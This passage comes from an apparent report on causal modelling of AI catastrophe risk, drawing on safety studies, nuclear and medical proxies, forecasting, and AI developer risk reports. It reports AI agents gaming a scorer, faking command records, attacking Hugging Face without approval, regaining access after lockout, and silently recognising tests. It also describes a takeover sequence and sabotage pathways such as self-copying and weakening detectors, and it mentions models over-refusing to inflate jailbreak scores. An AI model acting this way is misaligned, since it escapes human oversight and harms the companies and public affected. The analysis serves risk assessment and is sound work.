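Recognition alone could explain o3's result in this way only if the share of tests that o3 didn't recognise had fallen to about a thirtieth of its earlier level. A change that large seems unlikely, so the training probably helped. But it is hard to say how much, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

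Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this kind of silent recognition in six open models. They built simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a prompt comes from a test or an ordinary conversation. Given one prompt of each kind, the best detector for each model ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. The strength of the internal signal also barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

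The detectors may have picked up partly on style, since test questions don't read like ordinary chats. The study also didn't measure whether the models behaved better when the signal was strong. Still, the results suggest that searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will miss many cases. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

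Models might behave well in tests because they are hiding other aims, or because they are trying to give researchers what they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers the second explanation for some apparent scheming, without ruling out the first. Either way, the test overstates how much a safety measure helps. The paper defines evaluation awareness as how much a model's outputs change in response to cues that it is being tested. Researchers can check for this by running the same task with the cues and with as many of them removed as possible, then reporting both failure rates. If the measure helps only when the cues are present, the modeler shouldn't count on it in deployment.

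### Ten failures and automated researchers

The anti-scheming study tested one method on one kind of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested many methods on ten kinds, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, they chose a small open model that already showed it, so they didn't need to induce it. The model also had to score between 5% and 90% on every benchmark for that failure. A higher score would have left too little to fix, and a lower one might have meant that the model couldn't do the task.

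The methods came from AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, propose a way to train the model, carry out about 30 minutes of training, and submit the result to a separate evaluator. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the questions. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

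(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 5% on another, it scores 20% rather than 42.5%. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

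The agents made uneven progress on all ten failures. The best method against deception achieved 82% of the possible improvement, and the best method against sycophancy achieved about 26%. For every failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had no information about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI system improvised conversations designed to provoke the failure.

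Chen and colleagues required each of these unseen tests to involve the same mechanism as the original problem, so the tests stayed close to it. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, and their deception result concerns only lying under pressure. A modeler would need another experiment for a pathway in which an agent lies to protect its own plan.

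Results on unseen tests were much worse when the agents worked towards a single benchmark. One team trained a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the model is reading. Its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on the target benchmark and 2% on a second, and made the model worse on a third. Teams working on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, also found that they could raise their score on a single benchmark by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had achieved 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. Without that check, a developer could have chosen a model that looked much safer mainly because it had become less useful.

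Small samples also weakened the study's check on general ability. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to be significant. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and with five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. None of these drops was significant on its own, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

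For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents found a method that beat the best human proposal for each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), the top score would be about eight points too high. Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, which accounts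 for most of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found among 1,601 methods. The comparison is better evidence that agents can search through many ideas easily than that they have better ideas.

The study also partly addressed test recognition. In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model say more often that it was being tested. They could not detect unstated recognition, the kind Heidari and colleagues found. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, as the gains would have to in a commercial model.

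### A laboratory trial with novices

In one pathway to catastrophe that begins with misuse, somebody with little training uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon. An early link in this pathway is that AI help makes a novice more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this link in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The result also bears on safety measures, because a safeguard that stops a model from helping novices can't remove more risk than the help adds.

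The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

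The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. At growing cells, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, but this difference fell just short of significance.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that at the rates that actually occurred, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

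After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Anyone including this link in a causal model should therefore use a range that includes a modest benefit, rather than treat the null result as "no effect".

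The trial does count against the largest effects people feared from these models. If AI had made novices ten times as likely to succeed, the effect would almost certainly have shown up in the results. The trial also shows why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to this link. The models did very well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This may be partly because novices couldn't tell when a model was wrong.

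The trial provides much less evidence about newer models. Participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and did most of their work with older systems. People also get better at using AI, and specialised tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as proposing the wrong DNA sequences. The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who can spot bad suggestions and ask better questions. It doesn't cover the rest of the pathway, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. A developer that relied on this trial to call a 2026 model safe would be assuming that none of these differences matters.

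### Measuring motive, capability and evasion separately

Huang and colleagues look at several early conditions at once. Their framework, inspired partly by theories of crime, treats loss of control as the joint result of three factors. *Misaligned motive* is a tendency to pursue aims that people didn't intend, and *harm-enabling capability* is the skill to act on them. *Monitoring evasion* is the extent to which a model can keep pursuing such aims despite oversight. They score each factor using existing benchmarks and some new tests, 29 in all, and multiply:

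loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Huang and colleagues then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the agent completed a harmful task and a separate AI monitor didn't catch it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. When they compared individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation. The framework therefore seems more useful for picking out models that need a closer look than for predicting where a given model will fail.

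The simulations weren't fully independent of the scores, because the team built each scenario around one aspect of each factor, such as self-preservation. That makes some correlation likely. At least one scenario also included instructions for the agent to take the forbidden step. A failure there may show that the agent follows bad orders, but it is weak evidence that the agent would form such an aim by itself.

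Huang and colleagues also used the scores to choose safety measures for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which failed in 32% of the cases. Training that targeted its worst motives reduced this to 25%. Training on every motive did no better and lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by nearly three points, compared with half a point for the targeted training. Telling the monitor about the model's particular weaknesses reduced failures from 32% to 30%, and combining this with the targeted training cut them to 22%.

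Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them, so a model that scores zero on any one should have a total of zero. That is a good reason to multiply rather than add, but it doesn't make the result a probability. Each factor would have to be a probability conditional on the ones before it, as in the invented developer's chain, and separate benchmarks don't measure conditional probabilities. The 13 models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, while Qwen3.5-27B failed in nearly a third of the simulations.

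The factors also influence one another. Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering raised their motive scores by 18% to 33% and generally improved their capabilities. Huang and colleagues leave such interactions to later work.

Their results on safety measures can't yet show whether multiplication is right. If the two measures reduce failures by independent proportions, combining them should give a failure rate of 0.32 × (0.25/0.32) × (0.30/0.32), or about 23%. If their effects add, the rate should also be 23%. The observed 22% fits either rule, since random error in 400 cases is about two percentage points. Stronger measures would give a clearer answer. If one measure against motive and another against evasion each halved the failure rate, the rate with both should be 8% under multiplication and zero under addition.

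## Testing whether a failure leads to the final outcome

Experiments can show that a safety measure makes a failure rarer, but they provide much less evidence on whether that failure leads to catastrophe. In the invented example, an unstopped harmful plan has a 5% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. That figure can't be tested in a sealed-off copy of the company's network, because it depends on what cloud companies, governments and many other people would do.

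Real incidents could test this link, but only slowly. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, about 59 unstopped plans would have to occur, all ending harmlessly, before modelers could conclude from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm is below 5%. They have to use indirect evidence instead, most commonly an earlier event that they can count.

### A proxy that misled doctors

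Medical researchers often use a proxy outcome, called a surrogate endpoint, because waiting for the real outcome would take too long. Lower blood pressure, for example, can stand in for fewer strokes.

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. A test of whether a treatment affects the proxy should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. His main condition is that once we know what happened to the proxy, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. With F for the failure, M for the safety measure and C for catastrophe:

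P(C | F, M) = P(C | F, no M)

The same must hold when the failure doesn't happen. This is close to the requirement that let us estimate a failure's danger once and reuse that estimate for every measure.

If the model has a single node for harmful plans, the hypothetical developer's training violates the condition. A harmful plan leads to catastrophe 1% of the time before the training and 1.75% of the time afterwards, because a larger share of the remaining plans are concealed. If the model has separate nodes for concealed and unconcealed plans, the condition holds, because a concealed plan has a 4% chance of leading to catastrophe both before and after the training.

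The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case of a proxy failing. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, irregular beats. Several drugs suppress those beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives. Patients in the trial first took a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. Only those for whom it did entered the main stage, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

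Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

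The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the additional deaths were of the kind they were meant to prevent. Yet both observations behind their use were correct. The drugs made extra heartbeats rarer, and patients with more extra beats died more often. The beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, and the drugs could themselves trigger a fatal rhythm. In a risk model, this would be a path from the treatment to death that bypasses the extra beats.

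A developer that trains its agents until they stop showing a warning sign takes a similar risk, because the sign may be only a symptom of whatever makes the agents dangerous. The heart researchers discovered their mistake by counting deaths. Nobody can check Prentice's condition that way for AI catastrophe, so a modeler has to look for other ways the measure could affect the outcome and argue that they are unimportant.

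### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have a better proxy, *core damage frequency*, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. Jackson and colleagues use core damage as their example of a top event in a fault tree, though this damage does the public little harm if the radioactivity stays inside the plant.

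The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in 1986 in terms of public health. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million per year. The NRC set the same proportion for deaths from cancer, or about 2 in a million per year.

Nobody could confirm risks that small by counting deaths. The NRC therefore also uses two benchmarks that engineers can calculate for a particular plant. Core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large, early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000. We can work out what has to be true for a plant that just meets these benchmarks to meet the health goals as well:

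(5 in 10 million) / (1 in 100,000) = 5%

(2 in a million) / (1 in 10,000) = 2%

A plant neighbour's chance of prompt death must be no more than 5% after a large, early release, and their chance of a fatal cancer no more than 2% after core damage. NRC staff have calculated that the actual chances are lower for the plants they studied. The proxy therefore comes with an explicit estimate of how likely the failure is to lead to death, which other engineers can dispute.

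Core damage works as a proxy mainly because a reactor can hardly release much radioactivity unless its fuel is damaged. Engineers can also study what follows core damage, both by testing how containment buildings stand up to pressure and by examining real accidents. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped. At Fukushima in 2011, three cores melted and a great deal of radioactivity escaped.

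These accidents also show why one benchmark isn't enough. A change that made core damage rarer but weakened the containment would improve core damage frequency, yet might increase the danger to the public. Regulators could detect this with the benchmark for releases. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power with four other safety-critical industries and found that all of them combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events, so regulators don't have to rely on the proxy alone.

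AI has no equally good candidate for an intermediate failure. The closest may be an escape, in which copies of an AI system run on computers its developer can't switch off. But AI agents might gain control of a company from inside without leaving its computers, and a gradual loss of control doesn't require an escape. Researchers also have no equivalent of the pressure tests, so they can't say how often an escape would end in catastrophe.

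### Incidents that went part of the way

Regulators also learn from precursors, which are real incidents that completed part of a pathway without reaching the final outcome. The committee under Harold Lewis that criticised Rasmussen's study in 1978 also recommended that the NRC examine such incidents, and a programme to do this began the next year. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, analysts rank events at American plants by the probability of core damage given what happened, or by how much a fault raised that probability.

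The analyst starts with an ordinary risk model of the plant and marks whatever failed in the incident as failed. Barriers that worked or weren't needed keep their usual probabilities of failure, since they might not work next time. The model then gives the probability that the incident would have ended in core damage.

Most precursors are undramatic. The NRC counts a faulty component as a precursor if the fault raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Its list for 2024 includes an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York that leaked because a gasket failed. A faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania appears twice, once for each reactor.

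For the invented developer, suppose an agent begins a concealed harmful plan and the company happens to catch it. The plan stays fixed as something that happened. The company's chance of failing to stop a concealed plan goes back to 80%, and the chance that an unstopped plan ends in catastrophe is still 5%:

0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

The incident had a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe. The same calculation for an open plan gives 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The first incident was therefore 16 times as serious, even though both ended harmlessly. If the company had failed to stop either plan, the analyst would treat that failure as given too, and the chance of catastrophe would be 5%.

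Precursors can also be used to estimate the yearly risk. In the model, each company has a 2% chance per year of a concealed plan, so 50 similar companies would expect one such plan in a year. Each plan has a 4% chance of leading to catastrophe, which makes the annual risk from concealed plans 0.08% per company. At that rate, there would be one catastrophe every 1,250 company-years on average, but one concealed plan every 50, so counting precursors gives an estimate about 25 times sooner.

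But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the count and the later probabilities. If companies discover only the concealed plans they stop, they will count one in five concealed plans, and their estimate will be a fifth of what it should be. The 5% is also still the original guess, because precursor analysis uses observations only for the early part of the pathway and then multiplies by the model's assumptions about the rest.

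The remaining barriers also need care, because the failure that did happen is evidence about them. Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues (2018), in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, address this problem for the NRC. Suppose two safety measures each fail 10% of the time and half of those failures have a common cause, so that both fail about 5.25% of the time. If we have just seen one of them fail, the chance that the other would also have failed is:

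0.0525 / 0.10 = 52.5%

An analyst who left the second measure at 10% would make the incident look about five times less serious than it was.

### The Hugging Face attack as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

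The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no general access to the internet. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to fool the scorer.

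These events map onto the nodes of the invented developer's model fairly well:

| Node | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent pursues a seriously harmful plan | Happened. Hundreds of agents attacked outside computers without any person's approval. |
| The monitor raises no alarm | Happened during the attack. OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. |
| Staff respond too late | Happened. Earlier alerts didn't lead OpenAI to stop the agents for good. |
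| The shutdown doesn't work | Didn't happen, although the shutdown took days. |
| Nobody outside the company regains control | Didn't happen. Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems. |

Both the second and third nodes apply because the warning signs began weeks before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. OpenAI says in its technical report that a security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, and that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

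The plan is harder to classify as open or concealed. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. But their methods would still have affected records that people read. Anyone defining a node for concealment would have to decide whether deceiving a scoring program counts.

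#### What stopped the sequence

The attack had already lost most of its force before OpenAI connected its own agents to it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July.

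A precursor analyst would treat Hugging Face's defences as a barrier with some probability of failing next time. The runs ended suddenly, apparently not in response to the attack, so the analyst shouldn't count on that happening again. If the runs hadn't ended, the coordinators might have kept going until Hugging Face acted.

Locking the agents out of Hugging Face also didn't end the danger. Agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. Some of them came from a different model, and they regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. A causal model that follows a single agent from plan to outcome has no node for this, or for how fast the attack spread. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. The agents' failures had a common cause, so treating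 them as hundreds of independent attempts would be badly wrong.

OpenAI's shutdown worked. The company began stopping the tests soon after the alert, and on 25 July it stopped all use and training of the main model involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. This delay is some evidence of how long a complete shutdown takes, even when a company controls the computers.

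#### What it reveals about the later links

The incident shows that an early part of the pathway is possible: agents can carry out a serious attack nobody asked for. It is much less clear how often this would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise its infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

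OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made now that it understands the incident. An alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it, as the one on 27 June showed. To address this, OpenAI's new rule says that responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

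The incident provides little evidence about the last link, from an unstopped plan to an irreversible loss of control. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and some of those that lost access to Hugging Face just waited or told the others that their credentials no longer worked. Agents trying to stay in control might have prepared for being locked out, so the incident doesn't show that people can generally regain control this easily. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

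The agreed scope of the investigation did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require researchers to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. To go deeper, they could remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Such experiments could also vary the agents' goal, or what they stand to lose if people stop them, which is the closest anyone could safely come to testing the later links.

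One of the investigators has suggested what those links might be. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a personal view that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. From there she describes a possible sequence:

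- The hidden agents bring newer, more capable models into the group.
- They weaken the systems meant to detect them.
- The company hands over so much work that they control it and the development of its next models.
- Governments and militaries come to depend on those models, so that the agents can seize power by force.

"More than halfway" describes how far the agents' behaviour has moved, not a probability. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, a hidden group would lead to takeover about 6% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure would be 66%. These figures are invented, and the Hugging Face attack gives little evidence for choosing between them because it ended before any of the four steps. Cotra's sequence is still useful to a modeler because each step is something a company could look for.

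She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because these agents weren't trying hard to deceive people and later ones might be. If she is right, precursors will become harder to find as they become more serious, and a falling count of incidents could mean that agents are safer or that they are better at hiding.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

Another approach is to ask people how much an intermediate event would change their estimate of the final risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this in two projects, using conditional forecasts such as the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 if a particular event happens by 2030.

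Not every event is worth asking about. If Q is an intermediate event, a consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy:

P(C) = P(Q) × P(C | Q) + P(no Q) × P(C | no Q)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of an intermediate failure, Q, at 1%. Even if Q would raise the risk to 50%, learning that Q didn't happen would lower it only to about 9.6%. The forecaster will almost certainly learn very little by waiting to see whether Q happens. A question is most informative when the event is reasonably likely and both answers would change the forecast.

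In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about which intermediate events would most change their view of the risk from AI. They arranged the answers as simplified Bayesian networks, and the interviews produced 75 questions. Superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate how informative each question was. On average, the new questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

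That is a relative improvement, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) suggests that even good questions may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Over several weeks, the two groups worked together to find the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds.

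Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

A question can be informative without reducing disagreement. Suppose the concerned group and the sceptics both give an event a 30% chance. The concerned group would raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 34% if the event happened and lower it to 14% if it didn't. The sceptics would move from 0.12% to 0.26% or 0.06%. Each group would learn a lot by its own standards, but the expected gap between their estimates would stay the same. The expected gap usually shrinks only if the groups disagree about how likely the event is.

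Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that different expectations about the next few years explained little of the dispute. Differences over the longer term mattered more, as did broader disagreements about how the world works and how much evidence an extraordinary claim requires. The groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. A causal model with nodes only for the next few years may therefore leave out most of what its readers disagree about.

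Researchers can't simply use a conditional forecast as the strength of an arrow in a causal model. A forecaster who learns that an AI system can copy itself may become more worried mainly because this shows that AI is advancing quickly. Preventing that one system from copying itself wouldn't slow the rest of the field, so it might reduce the risk much less than the forecast implies. To estimate the effect of a safety measure, researchers would have to ask, for example, how likely catastrophe would be if equally capable systems existed but a reliable barrier kept them from copying themselves.

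The answers are still worth recording before the events happen. Anyone who wrote down in 2025 how much an attack like the one on Hugging Face should raise their estimate can now compare that number with the actual increase.

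## How developers' risk reports and safety cases use these chains

Developers have to decide whether to use a model long before anyone can measure how often an early failure would end in catastrophe, and some publish their reasons. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour by its models as "low", having rated a similar risk "very low" six months earlier. The report combines two kinds of reasoning, a safety case and a causal model, and a reader has to follow both to judge what changed.

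### Argument and events

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer puts the conclusion at the top, then the claims that would justify it, then the evidence for each claim. A causal model is organized by events, with arrows showing which events cause others. The lines in a safety case show which statements are reasons to believe others, so a test result can appear there even though it causes nothing in the pathway.

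Suppose the invented developer wants to claim that the chance of an irreversible loss of control this year is below 0.2% (an invented limit). Its causal model puts the chance at 0.15%: 0.02% from open plans, 0.08% from concealed plans and 0.05% from bypass paths. If these numbers are right, the claim is true.

The developer can also use the model to find which numbers it most needs to defend. Even if the company's monitoring never stopped a concealed plan, the total would rise only to 0.17%, and the claim would still hold. But if the chance of a concealed plan were above 3.25% instead of the assumed 2%, the total would exceed 0.2%. The safety case therefore needs its best evidence on how rarely agents form concealed plans, which is also the hardest thing to test.

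For that evidence, the developer might offer several hundred clean trials and claim that the agents didn't recognise them as trials. That claim isn't an event and has no node in the causal model, but if it is false, the 2% loses most of its support. Anthropic wrote in a later post that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

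A developer that relies on only one of the two documents can build a sensible causal model but fill it with unreliable estimates, or gather strong evidence about failures that contribute almost nothing to the risk.

### From the pilot to August 2026

Anthropic has published three main assessments of this risk in ten months:

| Assessment | Main models | General claims | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
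| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 3 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. They judged their three general claims about the model insufficient on their own, so they also went through the pathways to catastrophe one at a time.

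The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept this structure with four general claims:

- Experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment found no dangerous, coherent goals.
- The model couldn't have undermined those tests.
- The model had limited ability to reason without leaving a trace, or to carry out long tasks by itself.

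These are claims in a safety case. The test results are weak evidence if the model could have undermined the tests, but the two are not connected in the sequence of events.

The events come in with eight pathways, which Anthropic kept in August with slightly different wording:

1. Models put less than full effort into safety research across many tasks.
2. A model sabotages a particular piece of safety research.
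3. A model plants hidden weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use.
4. A model corrupts the training data of future models.
5. A model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. A model keeps running inside the company without authorisation.
7. A model sabotages research at another large AI developer.
8. A model distorts decisions within a major government.

Each of these failure modes becomes a pathway only when somebody adds the events that must happen before and after it, and the barriers that might stop it.

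Most of them also end in a higher risk of some later catastrophe. Anthropic said in February that it was mainly concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as half. If that likelihood were otherwise 2% (an invented figure), an increase of half would bring it to 3%. A one-year model like the invented developer's would leave out most of this added risk. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without SB 53's thresholds for deaths and dollar losses.

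Anthropic considered the harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. The company has since moved some way towards the latter situation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes a securities filing of October 2026 in which Anthropic acknowledges that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform research.

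Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview came in between, in April 2026. It has separate sections on the evidence that the model can or can't reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Those abilities matter on nearly every pathway, since an agent without them would probably reveal what it was doing.

The August report covers events up to 15 July. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. However, the two ratings cover slightly different threats. The February rating included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes in August. Excluding a source of harm should lower a rating, all else equal, so the change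 from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view of deliberate misbehaviour has shifted.

### The argument in August

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards don't prevent. It then divides the risk into parts, which we can write as:

R = R(known) + R(pervasive) + R(context-dependent) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

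*Known* misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. *Pervasive* misalignment is unknown and affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. *Context-dependent* misalignment is also unknown, but appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. *Unlisted* risk comes through pathways other than the eight listed. *Engineered* misalignment is introduced on purpose, for example by corrupting the training data.

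For each of the first three parts, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm not mitigated

Its numbered claims then say which factors are small:

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2). Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5). |
| Unknown and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3). Catastrophic harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6). |
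| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4). Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated (Claim 5). |
| Unlisted pathways | The threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7). |
| Engineered | Risk is low (Claim 8). |

Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition and help only if somebody can measure the terms. That is fair, but the formulas make it easy to see which term an argument is about. They don't show the order of events, because everything between a model's misaligned aim and the final catastrophe is included in the term "expected harm if it exists".

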